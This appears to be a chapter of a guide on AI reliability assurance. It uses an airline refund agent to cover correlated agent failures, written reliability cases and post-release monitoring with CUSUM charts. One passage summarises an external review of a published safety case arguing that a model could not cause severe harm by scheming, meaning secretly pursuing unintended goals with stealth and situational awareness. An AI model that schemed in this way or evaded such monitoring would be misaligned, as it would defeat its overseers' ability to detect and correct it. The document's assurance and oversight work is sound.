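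That figure assumes that the two failures are independent. But a fault in the shared customer database might both make the agent skip the check and create a false record of it. Without the assumption, the airline can say only that both fail together no more often than the more reliable of the two fails, which here is 1 in 10,000. That is still ten times better than the target, and the airline can test everything it depends on.

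Limiting what the system may do can raise the acceptable failure rate to one that the airline can test. If no refund can exceed $500, two serious failures a day cost at most $1,000, which the airline may reasonably accept. But a cap on each payment doesn't limit the total. An agent that misread a common fare rule could make 2,000 wrong payments in a day and lose as much as $1 million, so the airline also needs a daily limit. For irreversible actions, Pan and colleagues recommend keeping human confirmation in early use, until the controls have been shown to work in the field. Human confirmation is only effective if the reviewers notice mistakes.

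Staged release exposes a few people first and expands as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe a version from Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage lasts only as long as earlier safe operation can justify. Small stages help because, by Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, the chance of at least one serious failure after 3,000 successful requests is about 50% over the next 3,000 but only 9% over the next 300.

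A staged release works only if the airline notices failures before the next stage begins. The early requests must also resemble later ones, so starting with the simplest tickets would give a misleading result. The first passengers bear a risk that the airline has not yet measured, which may be acceptable when the airline can repay them but is much harder to justify when the first failure could kill someone. Kalra and Paddock nevertheless regard pilot studies as a possibly essential step for self-driving cars, because no feasible amount of testing would show beforehand whether the cars are safe.

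### Why several agents may fail together

When a second agent checks the first, multiplying their error rates can give a very low combined failure rate, but the result is valid only if the agents fail independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that even runs of the same model fail independently because they use different random seeds and sampling temperatures, although it also considers what happens if this assumption is relaxed. Different seeds and temperatures don't change what the model learned in training, so a model that has misunderstood group fares can make the same mistake in every run, even if the wording differs.

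Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the assumption of independence in a preregistered experiment. Software scored the results by fixed rules, without an AI judge. In each of 6,000 tasks, one agent passed its work to another that ran on the same model. The first agent failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on about 14.6% of tasks, but both actually failed on 36.3%. Of the tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 90%.

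Some of this might have happened because the second agent received bad work from the first. But the researchers found the same pattern in arrangements where the agents never saw each other's output. If the airline's two agents each missed one wrong payment in 100 and overlapped to the same degree, about 95 of every 10,000 wrong payments would get past both agents, instead of one.

Using a different model helped, though the agents still failed together far more often than they would by chance. Choosing a model from a different vendor did not consistently help further. The likely reason, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), is that vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. The paper recommends remeasuring the correlation between failures whenever a model is updated.

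Programs written by AI show a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming problems to 12 models and combined the solutions by majority vote. Groups of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the share fell below 30%. In a well-known earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that people had written separately also tended to fail on the same inputs.

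Adding more agents doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the factor from the design effect to groups of agents. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 agents provide only as much information as about two independent ones. In Tunctürk and colleagues' chemical study, a majority vote of three models protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. If the voting software itself failed on 5% of tasks, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

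Multiplying success rates can also make a system look worse than it is. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' main experiment, both agents succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, but multiplying their success rates gives 38.1%. When agents tend to fail on the same tasks, fewer tasks are affected, which helps if every agent has to succeed but is a problem if one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

An organisation can avoid assuming that agents fail independently, but the resulting guarantee may be weak. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, at least one could fail on every task. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by measuring how often agents succeed together. In a test of four agents on 717 tasks, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. Data on single agents and pairs supported a guaranteed minimum of 24.6%, and adding data on groups of three raised it to 41.2%.

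They also warn against fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence between agents. In a simulation where the true dependence differed from the model's, a supposed 95% guarantee was correct in only 36% of trials with 250 tasks and 1% of trials with 2,000, because the extra data made the estimate more precise without correcting its error.

The airline can avoid most of these problems because its target is modest. It can test both agents and the payment service as one system and count serious failures at the end. The results then reflect any tendency of the components to fail together, and the airline still needs 2,995 different requests in each condition without a serious failure.

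## Putting the argument and its evidence in writing

Suppose the building team has fixed the refund agent's failures during tool faults. The validation team has tested the new version, version 8, on 2,995 different requests in each of the four conditions without a serious failure. An outsider who reads the test reports still can't tell why 2,995 requests are enough, whether the injected faults resembled real ones, or whether version 8 is the version now paying refunds. The airline needs a written argument, called a reliability case, that connects the results to the claim.

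A reliability case is a form of assurance case, a written argument that a system has some important property. The best-known form is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the safety case's formal introduction to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry.

An organisation that follows a standard mostly has to produce the evidence the standard lists. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report in NASA's archive, the main novelty of an assurance case is that it also requires an explicit argument that the evidence justifies the claim. In principle, this lets assurance cases adapt to a new technology sooner than standards can.

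### The parts of a case

The top claim is the statement that the airline wants readers to accept. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, says the top claim should identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating domain, who has authority over the system, and how much risk is acceptable. The airline's top claim would therefore name version 8, its model and its payment limit, as well as the target of 1 in 1,000.

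Sub-claims are smaller claims that together establish the top claim. The airline has one for each of the four conditions, and a fifth that passengers are using the version it tested. Each sub-claim needs evidence, an argument for why that evidence is enough, and a list of the argument's assumptions. The authors should also record known doubts, which specialists call defeaters. Each defeater gives a specific reason why a claim may be false or inadequately supported.

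The framework also warns against adding up pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. If one AI judge graded all four of the airline's tests, a blind spot in that judge would weaken four sub-claims at once.

Several published methods help authors to set out these parts:

- Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the argument as a tree. Goals are the claims, strategies explain how a goal divides into smaller ones, and solutions point to the evidence. It adds a view of the whole argument, so a reader can see a branch that ends without evidence.
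- Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) is a simpler notation that gives the argument an element of its own between the evidence and the claim. Authors have to write down why a test result supports the claim, a step they might otherwise leave to the reader.
- ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is an international standard that sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case, in whatever notation the authors choose. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) quotes the 15026 series as defining an assurance argument as "a reasoned, auditable artifact". The standard adds a common list of parts, although a case can contain every part and still argue badly.
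- AMLAS, from the University of York, adds a process for machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page explains that it combines this process with argument patterns, which are reusable outlines that developers fill in.

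AMLAS suits a company that trains its own model, such as a pedestrian detector. The airline rents its model and can't inspect the training data, so it could follow the stages on requirements, verification and deployment but would have to record much of the rest as unknown.

### A case for the refund agent

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a reliability case before giving a system more autonomy, and they offer a short set of headings. The airline could fill them in on one page:

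| Heading | Airline's entry |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Version 8 reads refund requests, checks identity, applies the fare rules and pays |
| Operational envelope | Tickets the airline sold itself, refunds within the payment limit, and the listed tool faults and data formats |
| Failure definition | Serious failure: a wrong payment, or a payment without an identity check. Wrong refusals and needless handovers have their own target |
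| Metrics | Serious failures per refund request in each condition, with a target of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence |
| Test evidence | No serious failures in 2,995 different requests per condition, under a plan dated before the tests |
| Monitoring | Serious failures and requests handled, counted by condition and version |
| Limits and refresh | Weakest for unexpected messages. Lapses when the model, prompt, tools or fare rules change, or on the expiry date |

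Pan and colleagues filled in the same headings for the California self-driving records, counting each time a car dropped out of autonomous mode as a failure. Their analysis shows how a limit can change a conclusion. Waymo's failure rate per mile fell by about 2% a month, which looked like a slight improvement under a simple statistical model. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as that model assumed. After allowing for this, the researchers could not distinguish the trend from no change, so they recommended further monitoring and advised against reporting progress.

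The one-page summary leaves out the argument, which the airline has to write for each sub-claim. This is the one for tool faults:

- **Sub-claim:** During the listed tool faults, version 8 fails seriously on at most 1 request in 1,000, at 95% confidence.
- **Evidence:** The validation team injected a fault into each of 2,995 different requests and found no serious failures.
- **Argument:** An agent with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of this result.
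- **Assumptions:** The injected faults resemble real ones, the results are independent, and the graders did not miss a failure.
- **Doubt:** In every injected time-out, the simulated payment service failed before it sent any money.

The doubt is about the first assumption. Suppose the money leaves the account before the time-out in 30% of real tool faults, and the agent pays again in 1% of those cases. It then pays twice in 3 out of every 1,000 requests with a tool fault, three times the target. The test would still find no double payments because it never created the situation that causes them.

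Until the airline resolves this doubt, the sub-claim is unproven, and so is the top claim, because it covers all four conditions. The validation team could study past payment faults and repeat the test with the same mix of faults. It should also confirm that the payment service rejects a second payment with the same request number. If a double payment gets through, the doubt becomes a known failure, and the airline has to withdraw the claim for that condition.

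*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a template for recording doubts like this one, with fields for the reason behind the doubt, its assumptions and its possible impact. The reason matters most when a team dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can then check the team's reasoning. An entry such as "We consider this unlikely" would be inadequate if the airline had never looked at its payment logs.

### The records behind the case

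Some sectors and laws also require technical documentation, but any reliability case needs records that an outsider can compare with something else. The airline could assign them as follows:

| Record | Who keeps it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| System version and configuration | Building team | Whether the files in use match the files tested |
| Test data and results | Validation team | Whether regrading a random sample gives the same results |
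| Failed tests | Validation team | Whether every run in the test system's log appears in a report |
| Approvals | Accountable executive | Whether each approval came before that version's first payment |
| Exceptions | Chief risk officer | Whether each exception lapsed on time and includes the objections |
| Change history | System owner | Whether any file changed without an entry |
| Logs | Operator | Whether the refunds in the log match the bank's records |
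| Incident reports | System owner | Whether a sample of passengers' complaints led to reports |

Records of failed tests are the easiest to lose and among the most informative. If the team tested 20 versions that each had a 5% chance of passing despite missing the target, it would expect one to pass by luck. A reader who saw only the report of that pass could not know that the team had tested 19 other versions.

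Pan and colleagues want each log entry to link the task and the system's configuration to the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions it checked, any human intervention and the final effect. The airline can hide passengers' names, as long as an investigator can trace each refund from request to payment. The team building the system shouldn't be able to edit these logs, because they are also evidence about its work.

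Evidence has to refer to an exact configuration because the count of successful requests restarts with each new version. If version 7 handled 1,500 requests without a serious failure and version 8 handled another 1,495, the airline can't present them as one test of 2,995 unless it shows that the change between the versions made no difference.

A version label is weak evidence on its own because someone can edit a file without changing its label. The team building the system can instead record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. An assessor then recalculates the codes on the live system and compares them with the recorded ones. This works for the prompt, tool settings and ordinary software. For a model that runs on the supplier's computers, the airline can record only the version name and date that the supplier gives, so the case should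 list as an assumption that the supplier reports versions honestly.

The test also needs a version record. Pan and colleagues point out that agents' results vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. If the validation team replaced its AI judge between two tests, a lower failure rate might mean only that the new judge misses more failures.

### The Nimrod Review and Leveson's objections

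On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to inquiry passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave found it "riddled with errors". The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

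Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced work on the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base took no part in it, and few knew that the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the one that proved fatal, remained open or inadequately controlled.

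Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote long documents partly to justify their invoices and partly for "thud factor", the impression of thoroughness that a heavy report makes when it lands on a desk. Cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process without asking whether the argument was sound. Haddon-Cave had also seen GSN diagrams several yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort.

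Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the safety case itself, which *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines as an argument for why a system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to write such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence that doesn't. Leveson also criticises cases that engineers write after finishing the design, when a serious problem is expensive to fix. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

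The refund agent's case could go wrong in the same way. A team that has spent months on version 8 will naturally tend to write 200 pages about the requests it handled correctly. The staff who deal with passengers' complaints know more about its mistakes, but the team may not think to ask them.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The inquiry recommended shorter documents that the organisation writes itself, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. It also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would not start by assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed this idea and rejected it.

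In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend the method against some of the criticism. They reject the premise that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development, and early researchers did recommend developing the case alongside the system. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection.

### Do the remedies work?

One remedy is to require a search for doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that authors look for defeaters systematically and document how they answered each one. It also suggests writing a counter-case, an argument that the top claim is false. The airline would assign someone to argue, as convincingly as possible, that version 8 has more than 1 serious failure in 1,000 requests.

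The best evidence for this comes from practitioners' accounts. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, 12 of whom had used defeaters. One said that a team that had already written a safety case for each of its releases found about 25 problems it had not seen before when it tried defeaters, and that it could not easily fix about 12 of them.

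This result is striking, but it rests on one team's recollection, and the researchers recruited participants from their own professional networks. The interviewees found it hard to know when to stop looking for doubts. A sensible rule for the airline might be to continue until people who did not build the agent have searched every sub-claim for doubts and found none that would change the decision.

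There are few published safety arguments with recorded defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a search of two decades of research that found only six, even after the researchers added their own work.

Some researchers use AI to generate doubts. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 of them, written for an adaptive cruise control system and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One is that nobody can predict how a machine-learning component will fail without understanding its internal workings, which is true of almost every such component. The doubt about time-outs is more useful to the airline because it leads directly to a new test.

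*LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes that language models review whole cases. If the model finds no issues, its instructions tell it to explain why the case is perfect. But the model may have missed a problem, so this instruction repeats the mistake that defeaters are supposed to correct.

Independent challenge is the most common remedy. All 19 of the practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had used some form of review, though one was uncomfortable with how much trust people place in it. Only five described checking each step of the argument to see whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Some reviews may correct only spelling and diagrams, so the airline should ask what a review covered before counting it as evidence.

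A third remedy is for engineers to state how confident they are, in words or as a number. Numerical methods assign a value to each piece of evidence and combine the values into one figure for the top claim. Thirteen of the practitioners, a majority, had a negative opinion of these methods, and only two had used one on a real system. A method with two inputs per element would need about 1,000 judgements for a case with 500 elements.

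The combined number can also be misleading. If the airline were 95% confident in each of ten sub-claims, multiplying the figures would give about 60%, which is too low if the sub-claims share the same doubts. Diemert and colleagues report that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples for several such methods, but had little success or got implausible results.

Another approach is to count how many of the identified doubts the team has resolved, such as 23 out of 25. A team can raise that score by adding doubts that are easy to resolve, and one of the two still unresolved may be the most important. The airline would do better to name the weakest part of its case and explain why it accepts the remaining risk. The 95% in its claim accounts for the chance of a lucky run of test requests, but not for the chance that the simulated payment service was unrealistic.

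None of this shows that assurance cases make systems safer or more reliable. Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether money spent on assurance cases would do more good elsewhere, and judged the evidence for the method's value to be poor. They add that most safety activities have the same problem. A controlled comparison would require a company to assure the same system twice, which few managers would pay for. The reason for writing an assurance case is therefore mainly common sense, since an argument is easier to challenge when it is written down.

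### Published cases for AI systems

AI developers have adopted the safety case quickly, and engineers from older industries have criticised the results. Feakins and colleagues reviewed cases and templates for the most advanced models. In one template, no argument connects the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack to the evidence for it. More broadly, they complain that developers mostly argue for safety at release, based on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are considered safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the argument.

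Feakins and colleagues offer an illustrative alternative in GSN, with separate branches for controls during development, at release and afterwards. No developer has tested it on a real release decision. The criticism applies only partly to the airline, which can't change how its supplier trained the model. But the airline did decide to put the identity check in the payment service, so its case should include the reasons for that design as well as the test results.

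The most detailed outside review of a published AI case so far concerns Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. The company argued that to cause such harm, a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. It cited tests indicating that Gemini lacked sufficient ability.

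Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four months of one person's work. They praised the company for publishing the case and found it unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. They also found gaps in most of its parts:

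- **Purpose:** They could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to release the model or was only a research exercise.
- **Top claim:** It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition, such as losses above $1 billion from one incident.
- **System:** It did not specify whether the "AI model" included the tools, memory and safeguards around it. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
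- **Argument:** Severe harm may not require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anybody hiding anything.
- **Evidence:** The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.
- **Doubts:** The company listed some defeaters but did not measure the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

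The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if the document was only research. They had limited contact with the company, so some of the missing material may exist in private. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, also helped to create Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of that method. Even so, anyone who reads the case closely can see several of the gaps, such as an undefined term in the top claim.

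A smaller team could apply the same questions to the refund agent in a few days. Its case defines a serious failure, names the version and lists what is outside the envelope. The reviewers' question about how long a case remains valid is harder for the airline to answer. They point out that AI developers keep working to improve some of the abilities that a safety case relies on the system lacking. They recommend that every such case include a sub-argument about which observations would make it invalid. For version 8, one would be a payment fault of a kind that the validation team never injected.

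## Monitoring the system after release and re-testing after changes

Suppose the validation team repeats the tool-fault test with realistic payment faults, version 8 passes, and the airline releases it. After that, passengers will send messages nobody anticipated, the fare rules will change, and the supplier may update software the airline never sees. Some companies have legal duties to monitor their systems and report incidents. Whether or not it has such duties, the airline needs monitoring to detect changes in conditions, because its claim lapses when they change.

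A monitoring plan should state what the airline measures, how much of the traffic it samples, what level causes an alarm, who is responsible for responding, what that person does, and what records the airline keeps.

| Signal | Sample | Alarm | Owner | Response | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | Software checks every payment, and staff review a random sample of requests | Failure chart reaches its limit | Operator | Staff approve every payment until the team finds the cause | Chart, with the logs behind it |
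| Wrong refusals and needless handovers | Same random sample | Monthly rate exceeds its own target | System owner | Building team investigates | Monthly report |
| Mix of requests | All requests | A ticket type's share leaves the range that the test results support | System owner | Validation team recalculates the failure rate | Dated recalculation |
| Tool faults | All tool calls | A kind of fault that the tests did not include | Operator | Staff handle the affected requests | Incident report |
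| Version in use | Every payment | A version that is not on the approved list | Operator | Payment service rejects the payment | Rejection log |

The software in the first row has to work independently of the controls it checks. If it used the same fare table as the program that approves payments, neither would detect an error in the table.

Passengers' complaints are a useful addition to sampling but a poor substitute for it, because a passenger who receives too little will probably complain, while one who receives too much may not.

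The airline's response should depend on what it finds. Pan and colleagues describe five increasingly strong responses: additional logging, pausing the agent, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action, and isolating the whole system. They suggest judging the arrangement by the severe actions it misses, the burden of false alarms, how long it takes to detect and contain a problem, and the share of unsafe actions it stops before they have any outside effect.

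### What practitioners told NIST

An airline would not find an accepted method for monitoring an AI system after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". NIST published their report in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on three 2025 workshops with participants from government, industry and universities, and on a review of 87 papers.

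The report sorts monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: does its infrastructure provide a consistent service?
- Human factors: how do people interact with it, and is it clear to them?
- Security: where is it open to attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and rules?
- Large-scale impacts: what wider effects does it have on people?

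The airline's claim belongs mainly to the first category, where practitioners mostly knew what they wanted to measure but not how to measure it. They asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and they wanted agreed baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare a system's outputs with.

Logging is difficult because the parts of an AI system often run in different places. The refund agent's records may be split among the model's supplier, the booking service and the bank, and an investigator who can't match the three sets of records can't reconstruct a payment. Better logs also contain more personal data, which the airline has to protect.

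Incentives may be the hardest problem to fix. Workshop participants said that customers have to be willing to pay for monitoring, that competition rewards speed, and that companies have little reason to report incidents. An airline that monitors closely will find more failures than one that doesn't, and may look worse as a result.

The report lists difficulties but does not measure how well any organisation monitors its systems. NIST chose the participants for two of the workshops, and the literature search ended in June 2025. Before release, the airline has to answer several questions that the report leaves open, such as how often to monitor and what should trigger a new evaluation.

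### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in inputs, surroundings or system behaviour that can invalidate earlier evidence. The airline can look for drift in the requests the system receives or in the system's failures.

It checks the requests by comparing recent ones with those in the test. Ticket types and languages are easy to count. To compare wording, software can turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together, and test whether recent messages cluster in new places. This needs no correct answers, so it takes little effort and can give a warning before anything goes wrong.

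A change in the requests may be harmless. School holidays bring more family bookings, for example, which the agent may handle well. It is more dangerous when performance falls but the requests stay the same, as could happen if a supplier's update tripled the failure rate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore treats shifts in data and losses of performance as separate things to test for. Testing for a loss of performance normally requires correct answers to compare against, which the paper describes as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

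*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method meant to avoid this requirement. The method uses disagreement between models to try to flag harmful changes and ignore harmless ones. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, and its detection rate varied between runs. The experiments used synthetic, image and healthcare data, so the airline would have to test whether the method works on refund requests.

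Checking for failures every day raises the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the airline ran one on each day's results for a month, it would have about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests are designed for data that arrive over time and account for the repeated checks.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tried two simple monitoring methods on customer-service messages sent to two brands. One compared successive blocks of results with an earlier baseline, and the other, a sequential test, processed results one at a time. Neither gave a false alarm on the brand whose results were stable. The paper calls its monitor a prototype, and one stable brand is too few to estimate how often false alarms would occur.

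### A cumulative-sum chart for the refund agent

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, one of the oldest sequential tests, adds up small pieces of evidence that a rate has risen and raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) traces the chart to a 1954 paper by Page.

Suppose the airline wants to know if serious failures rise from 1 to 3 per 1,000 requests. Each day it updates the chart:

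New value = old value + (failures found × ln 3) − (requests reviewed × 0.002), or zero if the result is negative

The two adjustments come from comparing how likely the day's results are at each rate. A failure is three times as likely at the higher rate, so each one adds ln 3, or about 1.1. The subtraction is the rise in expected failures, which is 0.003 − 0.001 = 0.002 per request. If staff review all 2,000 daily requests, the expected number of failures rises from 2 to 6, so the daily subtraction is 4 points. The airline also sets the alarm at 4, but the two numbers are unrelated.

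In this example the failure rate rises on the third day:

| Day | Serious failures found | Change | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | +3.7 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 6 | +2.6 | 6.3, alarm |

If negative values were not reset to zero, a good year would push the total far below zero, and a new problem would have to cancel out that whole decrease before the alarm could sound.

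Dividing the alarm level by the average daily gain gives a rough estimate of the delay. After the rise, a full review finds 6 failures a day on average, so the chart gains 6 × 1.0986 − 4 = 2.59 a day. A review of 100 random requests finds only 0.3 a day, so the gain falls to 0.3 × 1.0986 − 0.2 = 0.13.

| | All 2,000 requests reviewed | 100 requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures found per day, before and after the rise | 2 and 6 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
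| Subtracted each day | 4 | 0.2 |
| Average daily gain after the rise | 2.59 | 0.13 |
| Approximate average delay | 1.5 days | 31 days |
| Serious failures during the delay | 9 | 185 |

The estimate ignores the resets to zero and the chart's once-a-day updates. Accounting for both gives average delays of about 2.3 and 28 days. By either estimate, with the small sample the airline would make six serious mistakes a day for about a month before it had good evidence of a problem. Reviewing 500 requests a day would cut the delay to about six days.

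A more sophisticated formula would not shorten the delay much. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), when the rates before and after the change are known, the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay at a given rate of false alarms. To detect the change sooner, the airline has to review more requests or accept more false alarms.

### False alarms and missed failures

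The chart can raise an alarm by chance even if the agent has not changed. If the agent's true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 10 months under full review, and about once every 2.7 years with 100 requests a day. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) says that neither the average time to a false alarm nor the average time to detection is enough on its own to describe a chart's performance. The airline could halve the delay by lowering the alarm level to 2, but false alarms would then be much more common, and staff might start to ignore them.

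The chart can also miss small breaches of the target. At 1.5 serious failures per 1,000 requests, the agent is missing its target, but a full review finds only three failures a day, and the chart's value falls by 0.7 a day on average. It tends to rise only when the rate exceeds about 1.8 per 1,000. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) notes more generally that a chart designed to detect one size of change may be slow to detect another.

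A monthly count of serious failures fills much of this gap. At 60,000 requests a month, an agent exactly at the target of 1 serious failure per 1,000 requests averages 60 failures and would reach 74 in fewer than one month in 20. An agent at 1.5 per 1,000 averages 90 and would reach 74 in nearly every month.

Rare conditions are harder to monitor, because the airline's claim covers each of its four conditions separately. If tool faults affect one request in 100, they occur in only 20 requests a day. Even if staff review all 20, they would need about five months to detect a rise from 1 to 3 serious failures per 1,000. The airline should therefore also repeat the injected-fault test on a schedule, since the test system can produce 3,000 requests with tool faults in a day or two.

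All these figures assume that reviewers catch every serious failure. If they catch 80%, a full review finds 4.8 failures a day after the rise instead of 6, and the delay doubles to about three days. If they catch less than about 61%, the chart no longer tends to rise. The airline can estimate the share of failures that reviewers catch by adding requests with known mistakes to their queue. If it then multiplies the daily subtraction by that share, a catch rate of 80% lengthens the delay by only a quarter.

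Using an AI judge to extend the human review is another option. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a model label a large number of answers and use a small number of human labels to correct its bias:

Estimated failure rate = judge's rate on the unreviewed requests + (human rate − judge's rate) on the reviewed ones

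If the judge reports too many failures, the human-reviewed requests show the excess, and the second term subtracts it. The guarantee on false alarms holds no matter how poor the judge is, but a poor judge saves little time.

The researchers tested this on a small language model that answered questions. At each step they had one human label and 15 labels from the judge. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method that used only the human labels. With the strongest judge they tried, the combined method raised it at about step 450. These gains are modest. The default setting also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over a full run.

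Their method also tracks the average error since release, which works better for an agent with a short history than a long one. If the refund agent had 1 serious failure per 1,000 for 300 days and the rate then rose to 3, the average since release would take another 300 days to reach 2. A CUSUM resets at zero, so a long good record doesn't cause this delay.

### Why counts need exposure

The CUSUM subtracts 0.002 for each request reviewed, so it adjusts automatically when traffic changes. Suppose a storm cancels flights and the agent receives 4,000 requests a day. At an unchanged rate of 1 in 1,000, it makes four serious failures a day instead of two, and the CUSUM subtracts 8 points instead of 4. If the airline kept subtracting 4, the chart would gradually rise, and a long disruption could set off a false alarm.

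The California self-driving records from 2017 to 2019 contain 479 disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues modelled each company's monthly disengagements as proportional to the miles it drove and estimated how the rate per mile changed over time.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate | Variation, as a multiple of what the simple model expects | Trend distinguishable from zero |
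|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 | No |

By raw counts Waymo looks worst, but per mile it has the lowest rate.

The last two columns show how far the trends can be trusted. The simple model assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. Waymo's counts varied more than that, perhaps because the routes or the fleet changed, so the researchers multiplied the margin of error by the square root of the ratio of the variance to the average. For Waymo this is √2.03, or about 1.4. Before the correction, Waymo's downward trend was 1.9 standard errors from zero, close to the usual cut-off of about 2. Afterwards it was only 1.3. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI still passed the cut-off after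 the correction, at 6 and about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

This analysis demonstrates a method but is a poor guide to which cars were safer. A disengagement is not a crash, and the records omit dangerous moments when nobody took over. The analysis also combines all of a company's vehicles, and Zoox had driven too little for its flat trend to mean much. The correction widens the margin of error but doesn't explain why the counts varied.

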